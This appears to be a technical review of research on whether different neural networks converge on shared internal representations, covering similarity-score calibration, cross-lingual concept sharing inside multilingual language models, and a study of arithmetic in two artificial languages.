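With 768 numbers per vector, unrelated models would score about 0.43 on 1,024 sentences and 0.07 on 10,000. Real vectors vary mostly along fewer directions, which lowers these chance scores but doesn't eliminate them. The chance level of the neighbour score doesn't depend on how many numbers each vector has.

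Deeper networks are more likely to produce a high similarity score by chance, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Suppose that two unrelated layers score above 0.2 by chance one time in twenty. Two networks with two layers each allow four comparisons, and if these are independent, there is a 19% chance that at least one exceeds 0.2. Two 12-layer networks allow 144 comparisons, which raises the chance above 99%. In practice neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the increase is smaller, but the chance still grows with depth.

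Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the pairs many times. They find the score $\tau$ that only about 5% of the shuffles exceed, and rescale the observed score $s$:

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

If a study reports its best pair of layers, each shuffle has to go through the same search.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that is sensitive only to short distances showed no agreement after calibration. They concluded that models converge on which items are neighbours but not on how far apart they are, and called this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. Their results remove most of the evidence that better models agree more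 in overall geometry, but don't show that the geometries have nothing in common.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* distinguishes relations from distances, rather than local from global structure. One of its measures joins all the items into the shortest possible network for each model and counts the links that two models share. Although this measure is global, *From Plato to Aristotle* notes that it also rises with model size. If shared links must also have similar lengths, calibrated agreement falls towards zero as the tolerance for differences in length tightens, both for the network and for nearest neighbours.

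### Larger test sets and finer distinctions

*Back into Plato's Cave*, by Koepke and colleagues, questioned the neighbour score using the example of a photograph of a car. In a small collection, both models may choose the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. In a collection of millions, the vision model finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car, so their choices no longer match even though both are reasonable.

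With ten neighbours, the score between a vision and a language model fell from 0.135 among 1,024 items to 0.008 among 15 million. It stayed stable when the number of neighbours was always 1% of the collection's size. Pairs of language models and pairs of vision models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large collections, so a large collection doesn't eliminate fine-grained agreement.

This also weakens the Aristotelian version of the hypothesis. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1%, so the "local" agreement that survived calibration is rather coarse. It shows that both models place cars near other cars. Likewise, among a million items, the trend with language ability disappeared at ten neighbours and returned when the neighbourhood was 1% of the items.

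Koepke and colleagues then looked for the level of detail at which the models stop agreeing. They computed the rank correlation between the two models' full lists of distances on a standard set of labelled photographs. The correlation was highest, at 0.75, when they kept only the three main directions of each space, and fell to 0.55 as they added the rest. Vision models agreed with each other on fine detail, and so did language models, so the discarded directions were not noise. Rotations between monolingual models show a similar pattern, matching the broad layout well but leaving a large error in the smaller directions.

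Doshi and colleagues prefer a measure called information imbalance, partly because the neighbour score depends on sample size. They take an item's nearest neighbour in one space and find its rank among the item's neighbours in the other. If the nearest English neighbour ranks fourth in German, the neighbour score with $k=1$ counts this as a complete miss, whereas information imbalance counts it as nearly right. Information imbalance is 0 for perfect agreement and 1 for unrelated spaces.

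Koepke and colleagues paired text with images, audio and video, but not with translations. A sentence and its translation share far more information than a photograph and its caption, so the drop would probably be smaller between languages, though how much smaller is unknown.

### Untrained networks that resemble each other

*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, May 2026) compared 14 language models on 800 reasoning problems. The trained models had an average CKA of 0.612, but the same architectures with random weights scored 0.864. The neighbour score was also lower for trained models (0.435) than for untrained ones (0.592). Usama and Chang concluded that much of the similarity comes from shared architecture and that training makes models less similar.

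An untrained network can score highly because its vectors still depend on its input. Suppose a network gives each word a random vector and averages the vectors in a sentence. "The dog barked" and "the dog slept" share two words out of three, so their vectors have a cosine of about 2/3, while "interest rates rose" is almost perpendicular to both. A second network with different random word vectors gives about the same cosines for these sentences.

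An untrained English network with random weights gives similar vectors to *the dog barked* and *the dog slept*, which share words, and a less similar one to *interest rates rose*. A random German network does the same with *der Hund bellte*, *der Hund schlief* and *die Zinsen stiegen*, because translations tend to repeat words where the originals do. CKA between the English and German vectors is about 1, and swapping the first and third German sentences lowers it to about 0.63. The correct pairs therefore score higher than the wrong ones even though neither network has learned anything.

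The average CKA of 0.612 between trained models is probably low because of their later layers. Usama and Chang also split each model at the layer where a simple classifier could first predict whether its answer would be correct, and CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. In the earlier layers, trained models therefore seem to resemble each other about as much as untrained ones do. Training may make models differ mainly as they prepare their answers.

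The models resembled each other more on problems that most of them failed (0.897) than on problems that most of them solved (0.830). This is harder to fit with the Platonic hypothesis, because if similarity came from an accurate picture of the world, we would expect the models to be more alike on the problems they solved. That happened only in mathematics.

### Which objections the language experiments meet

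Zhou and colleagues tested monolingual models with shuffled translations, retrieval after a rotation, and activation patching. Each test answers some of the objections.

| Objection | Shuffled translations | Retrieval after a rotation | Activation patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width inflates CKA | Met | Met | Met |
| Choosing the best layer inflates scores | Met at a fixed layer | Met at a fixed layer | Met only with a fixed starting layer |
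| Small test sets show only coarse agreement | Not met | Partly met | Partly met |
| Untrained networks also look similar | Not met | Not met | Largely met |

Shuffling measures the baseline directly. With CKA at 0.78 for translations and 0.17 for shuffled sentences, the formula of Gröger and colleagues gives a calibrated score of about 0.73. The true score would be slightly lower, because the formula uses the threshold that only 5% of shuffles exceed, and 0.17 is the average. Width therefore explains little of the similarity. But models can have a high CKA while agreeing on little more than a sentence's topic, and the example with dogs and interest rates shows that shuffling can't separate learned meaning from repeated words. It may not separate meaning from sentence length either.

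Retrieval requires finer agreement, because many sentences share a topic but only one is the right translation. But precision fell by 11 points when the number of candidates rose from about 1,000 to 5,000, and it could be much lower with millions. Untrained networks might also do better than chance at retrieval, because a rotation fitted on thousands of translated sentences can capture which words correspond.

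Running untrained networks on the same translations tests directly whether the scores are an artefact. In BERT comparisons by Wu and colleagues and by Zada and colleagues, trained models matched better than untrained ones, though only modestly in Zada and colleagues' study. In the Goldfish models, CKA rises with more training text, which also suggests convergence, since architecture and repeated words alone would not produce that rise.

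Patching is the best answer to the untrained-network objection, because a German model with random weights has not learned any capitals. A rotated English vector can reliably raise the probability of *Paris* only through something the German model has learned. Picking the best starting layer brings back the depth problem, but the rotated vector also beat the random one when the starting layer was fixed.

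Interventions also matter because models may contain the same information without using it. Usama and Chang trained a classifier on one model's vectors to predict whether its answers were correct. On other models' vectors, the classifier was right 66% of the time, slightly above the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions that carried this information changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of answers. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on related philosophical grounds that measures based on correlation can't determine what a representation is about. For instance, if fish nearly always appear with water, a vector that responds to both could stand for either. The paper suggests testing representations through tasks instead.

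### Agreement in how vectors act on the output

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared models by the effects of their internal vectors. In November 2026 they reported that language and vision models agree in these effects approximately up to a rotation. For each word $t$, they computed the direction at a given layer in which a small push most increases the model's tendency to produce that word:

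$$v_t=J^\top u_t$$

$u_t$ is the vector that the output layer uses to score the word. $J$ is a table of derivatives, averaged over many texts, that describes how a small change at the chosen layer changes the final layer. If the output layer scores *dog* by the first of two coordinates, and the layers in between swap them, then $v_{dog}$ lies along the second coordinate.

Murphy and Brostow compared the angles between these directions across 23 language models from five families. In late layers, the CKA, corrected for small-sample bias, was 0.78, compared with 0.002 when they shuffled the words. When they replaced the trained layers with random ones but kept the output vectors, CKA fell to 0.57. Much of the agreement therefore comes from the output vectors, but the learned layers add to it.

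They then fitted a rotation on 6,000 words and used it to carry the directions for 300 other words from one model to another. Pushing a model towards *dog* should also favour *puppy* over *carburetor*, so they examined the effects on about 2,500 other words. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 to 0.78 with those of the receiving model's own direction. The best unrestricted linear map reached 0.78 to 0.85, so the rotation achieved about 92% of the best linear map's correlation.

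The vision test used 19 image classifiers trained without text to assign photographs to numbered categories. Adding a rotated word direction from a language model multiplied the odds of the matching category by about 20. On a logarithmic scale, this is 23% of the effect of the classifier's own direction. From vision to language, the figure was 20%. The best linear map did only slightly better, at 27% and 23%. Agreement up to a rotation therefore means that a rotation achieves most of what a linear map can, which between vision and language is a minority of the full effect. About two thirds of the increase also went to closely related categories, so this agreement is again partly coarse.

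The agreement doesn't extend to every vision model either. DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, resembles language models by ordinary similarity scores, but in this comparison it did worse than a network with random layers. Murphy and Brostow think the agreement requires training on an output with meaningful categories.

Murphy and Brostow also explain why it makes sense to compare angles. Transformers rescale each vector to a standard length before a layer reads it. Essentially the only linear changes of coordinates compatible with this step are rotations, reflections and uniform scaling, all of which preserve angles. A model's computation therefore determines its angles. This doesn't explain why two models should have the same angles, and for that Murphy and Brostow rely on the Platonic hypothesis itself.

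All these tests use English words. Applying the method to separately trained English and German models would need a list of translated words for the rotation. It could settle whether a rotated English direction for *France* favours *Frankreich* over the names of other countries, which activation patching left unresolved.

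## Shared concepts inside multilingual large language models

When one model learns several languages, all the languages share the same coordinates at each layer, so researchers can look for shared meaning without first fitting a rotation. Most of their studies find that vectors near the input reflect each language's own words and script, vectors near the output reflect the words the model is about to produce, and translations lie closest together in the layers between. A theory based on artificial grammars also predicts this peak in similarity.

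### Similar subspaces with different centres

In *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022) studied this profile in XLM-R, a 12-layer masked model trained on 100 languages. For each of 88 languages, they took about 262,000 token vectors at every layer and computed their mean, $\mu$, and the main directions in which the vectors vary. Together these define the language's subspace, a flat region that contains most of the variation in its vectors. The median subspace had 335 of a possible 768 dimensions.

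They then tested how much the differences between subspaces matter to the model. At one layer at a time, they replaced each vector $x$ of language A with

$$V_BV_B^\top(x-\mu_A)+\mu_A$$

where the columns of $V_B$ are the main directions of language B. This removes whatever B's directions can't express, but keeps A's mean. In the middle layers, the model then predicted words in language A only moderately worse than when the researchers used A's own directions. When they used B's mean as well, predictions became much worse. The languages therefore differ mainly in their means, as Pires and colleagues had found for English and German. Once Chang and colleagues had subtracted the means, the average difference between two languages' subspaces in layers 6 to 11 was equivalent to a rotation of less than five degrees.

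Each language's mean vector also affects which language the model produces. Moving vectors from one language's mean and subspace to another's raised the share of predicted tokens in the second language from 10% to 47%.

A common subspace is a weaker property than coordinate alignment. Comparing subspaces can show that two languages vary along the same directions by similar amounts, but it doesn't pair texts with their translations, so the points could be arranged differently within the subspace. The middle layers also encode which language a text is in, as Wu and Dredze had found in multilingual BERT. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) uses strings that could be either Portuguese or Spanish and concludes that language-specific features are represented "everywhere".

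### English words in the middle layers

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) examined Llama-2, a family of next-word models whose training text was about 90% English. They used the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final prediction layer to a vector from an earlier layer. This gives the word the model would predict if it stopped at that layer.

One prompt asks for the Chinese translation of the French word *fleur* (flower) after four solved examples. With prompts of this kind, the first 40 of the largest model's 80 layers gave no meaningful prediction. From layer 41 to layer 70, the English word was the most probable, although neither the question nor the answer was in English. The Chinese word overtook it only in the last ten layers.

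Wendler and colleagues proposed that the model's middle layers work in a "concept space" that lies closer to English words than to words in other languages. They did not conclude that the model translates into English and back, because most of each middle-layer vector lay in directions that barely affect the prediction of words.

The logit lens can show an English word even when the vector it decodes isn't specifically English. In a simplified example, let the first coordinate of a vector represent the concept of a flower and the second the output language, with positive values for Chinese. Suppose the prediction layer scores *flower* with the weights (0.9, −0.4) and the Chinese word with (0.6, 0.8). A middle-layer vector at (1, 0) represents the concept but no language, yet the English word scores higher, 0.9 to 0.6. If a later layer moves the vector to (1, 1), the Chinese word scores higher,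 1.4 to 0.5.

### Averaging a concept over several languages

The logit lens only reads vectors, so in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used activation patching to change them. In their first experiment, they gave Llama 2 one prompt to translate a word such as *book* from German to Italian, and another to translate a word such as *lemon* from French to Chinese. They copied the vector at the end of the first prompt into the same position in the second, one layer at a time.

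| Layer at which the vector was replaced | Most probable answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | *Lemon* in Chinese |
| 12–16 | *Lemon* in Italian |
| 17–31 | *Book* in Italian |

At the end of the prompt, the vector therefore contains the output language some layers before it contains the concept. Two explanations fit this result. The model may store the concept separately from the language, or it may store a specifically German version of *book* and apply a rule for translating from German into the output language. The next experiment was designed to distinguish them:

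1. Write five prompts that translate the same concept, say *book*, between different pairs of languages. The input languages were German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and the output languages were Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean.
2. Run the model on each prompt and save the vector at the last token of the word to be translated, from a chosen layer up to the last.
3. Average the five vectors at each layer.
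4. Run the model on a prompt that translates *lemon* from French to Chinese, and replace the vectors at the French word with the averages.
5. Measure the probability of the Chinese word for *book*.

If each vector is the sum of a shared concept $z_{book}$ and a language part $z_{\ell_i}$, the average is

$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\left(z_{book}+z_{\ell_i}\right)=z_{book}+\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}z_{\ell_i}$$

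and the concept survives intact. If the model instead needs a specifically German or Russian vector to know which translation rule to apply, a mixture of five languages should confuse it, and the probability of the right answer should fall.

The probability rose. The average worked better than vectors from a single prompt, provided the replacement began no later than about layer 15. After that layer, the model has already copied the information it needs from the word to the end of the prompt. Averaging over several prompts in the same pair of languages did not produce this gain. Dumas and colleagues found the same improvement in other models of different sizes, including Llama 2 70B and Aya 23, which was designed to be multilingual. Llama 2 could also use a concept's averaged vector to write a definition of it.

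The vectors worked in another language without the rotation that patching between separate models requires, which is direct evidence of common coordinates. It doesn't show that concept and language are completely separate, since five somewhat different versions of *book* could also survive averaging if they had enough in common. Another weakness is that one of the five vectors came from the same Chinese word that was the correct answer, so it may have contributed more than the concept alone.

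### Shared features for grammar and meaning

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked for individual directions that several languages use. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates each vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list:

$$x\approx b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i$$

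Each direction $v_i$ is called a feature, and $f_i(x)$ is its strength. Most features have zero strength in any given text. Many have a recognisable meaning, such as "plural noun". If the model represents the plural in two languages with the same feature, the languages share coordinates for it.

Researchers took vectors from the middle layer of Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B in 23 languages. For each language, they trained classifiers to detect properties such as number, gender and tense, and identified the 32 features that most influenced each classifier. Up to half of these features were the same across languages. One feature was among the most influential for the gender classifiers in all 15 languages that mark gender. Removing the most widely shared quarter of the multilingual features lowered the average accuracy of the Llama classifiers to 64%. Removing all the multilingual features lowered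 it to 61%.

To check that the model uses these features, Brinkmann and colleagues also changed individual features while Llama translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed the tense, number or gender of the translation and rarely affected the other properties. But they chose the features by hand and often had to set them to values far above any that occur naturally, which sometimes produced nonsense.

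The overlap was about as large in Llama, whose training text was over 90% English, as in Aya, so balanced training text doesn't seem necessary for shared grammar. The comparison may overstate the sharing because the autoencoders learned their features from a mostly English corpus and could have missed features that occur only in other languages.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how such features work together in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024. The Anthropic researchers asked the model for the opposite of *small* in English, French and Chinese. They found features for the operation (finding an opposite), the word's meaning (smallness) and the output language, and could change each one separately. When they replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features taken from an English prompt, the model answered French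 and Chinese prompts with synonyms in the same language as the prompt. The synonym features had to be about four times their natural strength for this to work, but that threshold was similar in all three languages.

The circuits were similar but not identical. Of the 27 features the researchers classed as multilingual, 20 were active in all three prompts, but only 10 were influential in all three. The prompts were also chosen from cases where the method worked, and it gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

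For a broader test, the researchers ran paragraphs and their translations through the model and measured overlap as the number of features active in both divided by the number active in either. The overlap was low at the first and last layers, but in the middle layers it was high compared with that of unrelated paragraphs. It was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between Chinese and the two European languages. This goes against the simple version of the capacity hypothesis, but two models are too few to establish a trend, and the two may differ in more than size.

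### How sharing arises during training

In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) repeated the averaging experiment at 26 points in the training of EuroLLM-1.7B, a model for mainly European languages. They left English and both languages of the final prompt out of the average. Leaving out the prompt's languages removes the overlap in Dumas and colleagues' design. The new experiment used about 400 nouns and counted an answer as correct only if the whole word was right.

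For most language pairs, the model produced the right word from the averaged vectors at least as often as when asked to translate normally. This was already true early in training. The gains were largest for translation into English, smaller into Chinese and smallest into Russian, the same order as their shares of the training text.

Native speakers then examined the answers and found that some of the improvement came from ambiguous words rather than better translation. The French word *avocat* can mean a lawyer or an avocado. The model chose the fruit when translating normally and the lawyer when given the averaged vectors, probably because the other languages have separate words and the average contained only the intended sense. Similarly, the model copied the French *tour* unchanged into English when translating normally, but produced *tower* from the averaged vectors. This may explain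 part of the gain Dumas and colleagues observed, but their main conclusion still holds because the averages still had to carry the concept into another language.

EuroLLM's training text included translated sentences from the start, so its early sharing of concepts across languages may have depended on them. Its 26 snapshots, spread over 4 trillion tokens, are also well over 100 billion tokens apart. Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026), in *Copy First, Translate Later*, therefore trained their own 1.7-billion-parameter model and saved it every 185 million tokens. They used text in nine languages, half of it English, and did not deliberately add translations.

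The model was tested on single words in all 72 combinations of input and output language. It first learned to copy, and by 9.5 billion tokens it could repeat a word correctly 94% of the time. But it also copied words when asked to translate them, and copying accounted for up to 56% of its answers. Sometimes it copied only the beginning of a word. When asked to translate the German *irrtümlich* (mistaken) into French, it answered *irréparable*.

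The model first learned to translate word pairs with the same tokens in both languages, then pairs with some tokens in common. At about 11 billion training tokens, it began to correctly translate pairs with no shared tokens, which it can't do by copying. Its average accuracy was still only 32% at the end of the experiment.

The researchers combined layers from different points in training to find out when the shared middle layers had formed. They kept the bottom ten and top eight layers of the final model and inserted the six middle layers from an earlier snapshot. With middle layers taken after 18.8 billion tokens, about halfway through training, the combined model reached 90% of the final model's accuracy, and with those taken after 25 billion tokens it reached 98%. The complete snapshots from those two points did worse. The middle layers were therefore nearly finished before the surrounding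 layers had learned to use them fully.

This experiment shows when the middle layers became useful for translation, but it didn't examine whether their vectors for translated words coincide. The training text also contained small amounts of accidental translation. The experiment is still better evidence than EuroLLM that a next-word model can develop shared processing without a supply of translated sentences. However, its nine languages shared tokens, and Kallini and colleagues' models without shared tokens mostly failed to transfer.

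### Neutral or centred on English

Whether the shared region is neutral or English may matter little for zero-shot transfer from English, as long as translations end up in the same place. It matters more for bias, because a model that processes every language through English-like concepts could carry English distinctions and associations into the other languages.

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argue that the shared region is centred on English. They had four models write sentences in other languages and used the logit lens to check whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in earlier layers. In Mandarin, it appeared for 71% of words in Gemma 2, 69% in Mixtral, 55% in Llama 3.1 and 41% in Aya, the model trained on the most languages. English equivalents often appeared for nouns and verbs, but in Llama and Aya they seldom appeared for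 words such as articles and prepositions.

Schut and colleagues also tried to steer the models towards a topic by adding a vector for that topic to the models' internal vectors. Vectors computed from English sentences generally worked best, even when the model was writing in another language. They reason that if the internal space were language-neutral, vectors from all languages should have worked about equally well.

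English vectors could also work better because the model knows English best and represents its words with less noise. In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner and colleagues found that, for translation into Chinese and Russian, vectors from a prompt that only repeats an English word did no better than averages over many language pairs that excluded English. The comparison slightly favours the averages, since averaging itself reduces noise.

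The clearest evidence that sharing doesn't require English comes from models trained without it. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained 12-layer models on five languages, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text, and another on equal parts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese. They scored each feature by how evenly its activity is spread over languages:

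$$H(f)=-\sum_{l}p_l(f)\log p_l(f)$$

Here $p_l(f)$ is language $l$'s share of the texts that activate feature $f$. The score is zero for a feature that responds to only one language and highest for a feature that responds to all languages equally. In every mixture, the score rose towards the middle layers and then fell, and in the model without English it peaked at layers 5 and 6.

Harrasse and colleagues go somewhat too far in concluding that the shared space is a property of the architecture. Their four-layer models showed no such rise and fall, although those models were also trained on simpler texts. The score also can't rule out an English bias in the other models, because a feature that responds equally to all five languages may still favour English words in the output.

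Part of the disagreement comes from the measurements. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) applies two kinds of test to the same internal vectors. One decodes words from a vector, as the logit lens does. The other compares a vector's position with where each language's vectors usually lie. Decoding found more English. In Llama-3.1, it still showed a strong English signal between half and three quarters of the way through the layers, where the vectors were already closer to those of the task's languages. In Apertus, one of the most multilingual models, neither test found much English.

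One would expect this pattern if the prediction layer favours English words, as in the flower example, but Bayazit and colleagues stress that nobody can observe a model's internal language directly, so they can't say which test is closer to the truth. They also found an exception to the usual layer profile in OLMo-2, a model trained mainly on English, where the languages' vectors stayed in separate regions through nearly all the layers.

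An English default can also appear when researchers intervene in the model. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) combined patching with the logit lens on translations from English. When the target was Nynorsk, a form of Norwegian, the probability of Latin-alphabet tokens rose from about 50% at layer 15 to 94% at layer 19, while English function words peaked at 47% at layer 22 before fading. When the target was Russian, the probability of Cyrillic tokens stayed at 10% or less until layer 23. Patching showed a similar order, so the first language signal in the middle layers seems to reflect a default towards English and other common Latin-alphabet languages rather than the target language. This default may also affect how to interpret Dumas and colleagues' first experiment, in which Italian took over at layer 12.

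Lindsey and colleagues found a basis for this default to English in the internal connections of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model's features for concepts such as "large" respond to several languages, which suggests that the languages share these concepts. However, the features have stronger direct connections to the English words for the concept. Words in other languages depend more on additional features that combine the concept with the output language.

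## Two artificial languages for the same arithmetic

Real text gives a multilingual model several ways to align its languages, including shared words, accidental translations and passages that switch between languages. In October 2026, Riemenschneider and Frank published an experiment without any of these. They trained a small transformer on arithmetic in two artificial languages that have no tokens in common. The languages share only what they describe, which is 113 numbers and one or two operations. By changing the operations, the researchers could control how much the equations narrow down which number each token means.

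### Addition on a clock

Both languages use modular arithmetic, in which results wrap around after a fixed number. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the everyday example of a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 and ends at 1. Each hour on a clock face is 30 degrees, so adding 10 and 3 means turning 300 degrees and then another 90. The total, 390 degrees, points to the same place as 30 degrees, which is 1 o'clock.

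A transformer can learn to add in much the same way, as Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found. They trained one on addition modulo 113, where 112 + 1 = 0, and worked out its method from its weights:

1. Each number $a$ has a position on a circle, at the angle $wa$, where $w$ is a whole multiple of 360/113 degrees.
2. The model combines the sines and cosines of the two inputs into those of the angle $w(a+b)$.
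3. Each possible answer $c$ gets the score $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is highest for the right answer.

On a single circle with the smallest step, the right answer scores 1 and the next number scores 0.998, a gap too small to be reliable. The model therefore adds up the scores from several circles with different values of $w$ (five in Nanda and colleagues' main model), and only the right answer scores highly on all of them.

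The details are in dispute. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that networks of this kind start by adding the two points as vectors, and that a strict clock doesn't arise in practice. The numbers lie on circles in both accounts.

In the bilingual version, each language has its own number tokens, its own equals sign and its own prefix for each operation. A single transformer layer processes both languages and represents each token with 128 numbers. The model trains on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, the same pairs in both languages, and is tested on the rest. For each combination of operations, Riemenschneider and Frank analysed 20 models that got at least 98% of the test equations right in every language and operation.

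### Why correct sums don't identify the numbers

Suppose we know that all the sums in one of the languages are correct, and want to work out which token means which number. With addition alone, this is impossible. Take arithmetic modulo 5 and rename the numbers as follows, using one rule for the numbers being added (the operands) and another for the answers:

| Original number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
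|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New name as an operand, $2x+1$ | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| New name as an answer, $2x+2$ | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The equation 3 + 4 = 2 becomes 2 + 4 = 1, and 1 + 1 = 2 becomes 3 + 3 = 1, which are also correct modulo 5. All 25 sums remain correct, so we can't tell from them whether we have the original names or the new ones. We can rename operands and answers by different rules because the model stores separate vectors for a number as input and as output.

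The same thing works for any multiplier $k$ other than zero and any shift $d$:

$$(ka+d)+(kb+d)=k(a+b)+2d$$

Multiplying every operand by $k$ and adding $d$ therefore leaves every sum correct, as long as each answer is multiplied by $k$ and shifted by $2d$. Riemenschneider and Frank call such a renaming a task-preserving relabelling. Modulo 113 there are 113 × 112 = 12,656 of them, counting the one that changes nothing.

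No others exist. Let $\sigma$ rename the operands and $\tau$ the answers, so that $\tau(a+b)=\sigma(a)+\sigma(b)$. Setting $b=0$ gives $\tau(a)=\sigma(a)+\sigma(0)$. Let $g(x)=\sigma(x)-\sigma(0)$. The two equations then give $g(a+b)=g(a)+g(b)$, so $g(2)=g(1)+g(1)$ and so on, and $g(x)=kx$ with $k=g(1)$.

More examples can't remove the ambiguity, because the relabellings preserve the complete table of sums. *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry* (Xu and Kanan, 2026) demonstrates this with colours. Xu and Kanan tried to match two sets of colours using only the distances within each set, much as the dictionary-free methods match words. With nine hues evenly spaced round a circle, every rotation fits equally well. Giving the search 64 times as many attempts barely reduced the average error, from 0.638 to 0.623. Nine irregularly placed colours were easy to match without the extra attempts. Adding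 more hues on the same circle doesn't help.

### Subtraction and the larger of two numbers

With subtraction, the shift cancels:

$$(ka+d)-(kb+d)=k(a-b)$$

The answer zero therefore stays zero under every relabelling. It is also easy to find, because subtracting any number from itself gives zero. The other answers can still change places. In the example modulo 5, 4 − 1 = 3 becomes 4 − 3 = 1.

If a language has both addition and subtraction, the answers have to shift by $2d$ for addition and by zero for subtraction. Both operations use the same answer tokens, so $d$ must be zero. This leaves the 112 multipliers, which still mix up every number except zero.

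The operation max, which returns the larger of two numbers, removes the remaining ambiguity. Since $\max(a,a)=a$, each number must have the same new name as an operand and as an answer. The equations also determine which of any two numbers is larger, and only one way of naming the 113 numbers preserves their order. The renaming in the table fails because it would turn max(1, 2) = 2 into max(3, 0) = 1, which is false.

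### One subspace, different directions

Riemenschneider and Frank compared the languages using the model's final vector at the equals sign. For each language, they averaged this vector over all equations with the same answer and subtracted the language's overall mean. This gave 113 answer vectors per language, which they compared in three ways:

- Subspace overlap measures whether the eight main directions in which the answer vectors vary are the same in both languages.
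- Matched cosine is the average cosine between the two languages' vectors for the same answer.
- Cross-readout is the share of equations in one language for which the other language's output tokens give the right answer. Guessing would score 0.009.

| Operations | Answers with a fixed identity | Subspace overlap | Matched cosine | Cross-readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | None | 0.944 | 0.015 | 0.011 |
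| Addition, learned twice | None | 0.928 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Subtraction | Zero | 0.889 | −0.008 | 0.018 |
| Addition and subtraction | Zero | 0.855 | 0.039 | 0.012 |
| Addition and max | All | 0.924 | 0.843 | 0.125 |

With addition alone, the two languages use nearly the same subspace, but their vectors for the same number are unrelated. The overlap is far above the 0.216 found between separately trained models. The model's computation also depends on the shared subspace. Removing one language's eight directions while the model worked in the other language lowered accuracy by 99 percentage points, while removing eight directions taken from a separately trained model lowered it by 0.1 points.

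Similar subspaces, like those that Chang, Tu and Bergen found in XLM-R, are therefore no guarantee that translations have matching positions.

Adding the max task raises the cosine to 0.843. Extra training alone doesn't have this effect, since adding a second copy of the addition task under a different prefix changes almost nothing.

In models trained on subtraction alone, the answer zero is an exception to the averages. Its cosine is 0.907, compared with −0.016 for the other answers, and its cross-readout is 0.775, compared with 0.011. So the only answer that subtraction identifies is also the only one that becomes aligned. But in nine of the 20 models, zero carried over correctly in only one direction between the languages, and in the other direction the model nearly always produced the same wrong number.

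Riemenschneider and Frank also changed the architecture, training addition-only models in which each language used the same vector for a number as input and as output. Operands and answers must then follow one renaming rule, so $kx+d=kx+2d$ and the shift $d$ must be zero. This should identify the answer zero and no other number. Cross-readout in these models was 0.856 for zero and 0.013 for the other numbers. This is perhaps the strongest evidence in the study, because the algebra implied which number would align and the training examples had not changed.

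### Transfer between the languages

To test zero-shot transfer, the researchers added a linear classifier to predict whether the result of an equation was zero. They trained the whole model, including the classifier, on labelled equations in one language, then tested it in the other. Half the examples were positive, so guessing scores 0.5. They repeated the test for whether the result was one, and ran both tests again with the transformer frozen, so that only the classifier was trained.

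| Operations | Equals zero | Equals one | Equals zero, frozen | Equals one, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Addition, learned twice | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Subtraction | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Addition and subtraction | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.51 |
| Addition and max | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

Transfer works for the numbers that are aligned and fails for the others. The models with subtraction are the most informative because the same model succeeds with zero and fails with one, which a general difference in quality between models can't explain. The frozen results are much the same, so the common coordinates must already exist before the classifier is trained.

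### The relational identifiability hypothesis

Riemenschneider and Frank propose that relations in a shared world can align two languages by ruling out wrong correspondences. They call this the relational identifiability hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the two languages' words for an entity are more likely to align once no other pairing fits everything the model has learned. They present these relations as a source of alignment in addition to shared tokens and translated text.

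Roads and Love explored the underlying idea earlier, in *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems* (2019). They asked whether a child could match words to things by comparing how each set is organised. They scored possible pairings of word vectors and image vectors by how well the similarities among the words agreed with those among the images. The correlation between this score and the number of correct pairs was only 0.16 with ten concepts but rose to 0.98 with 300, because each concept then has a more distinctive set of relations.

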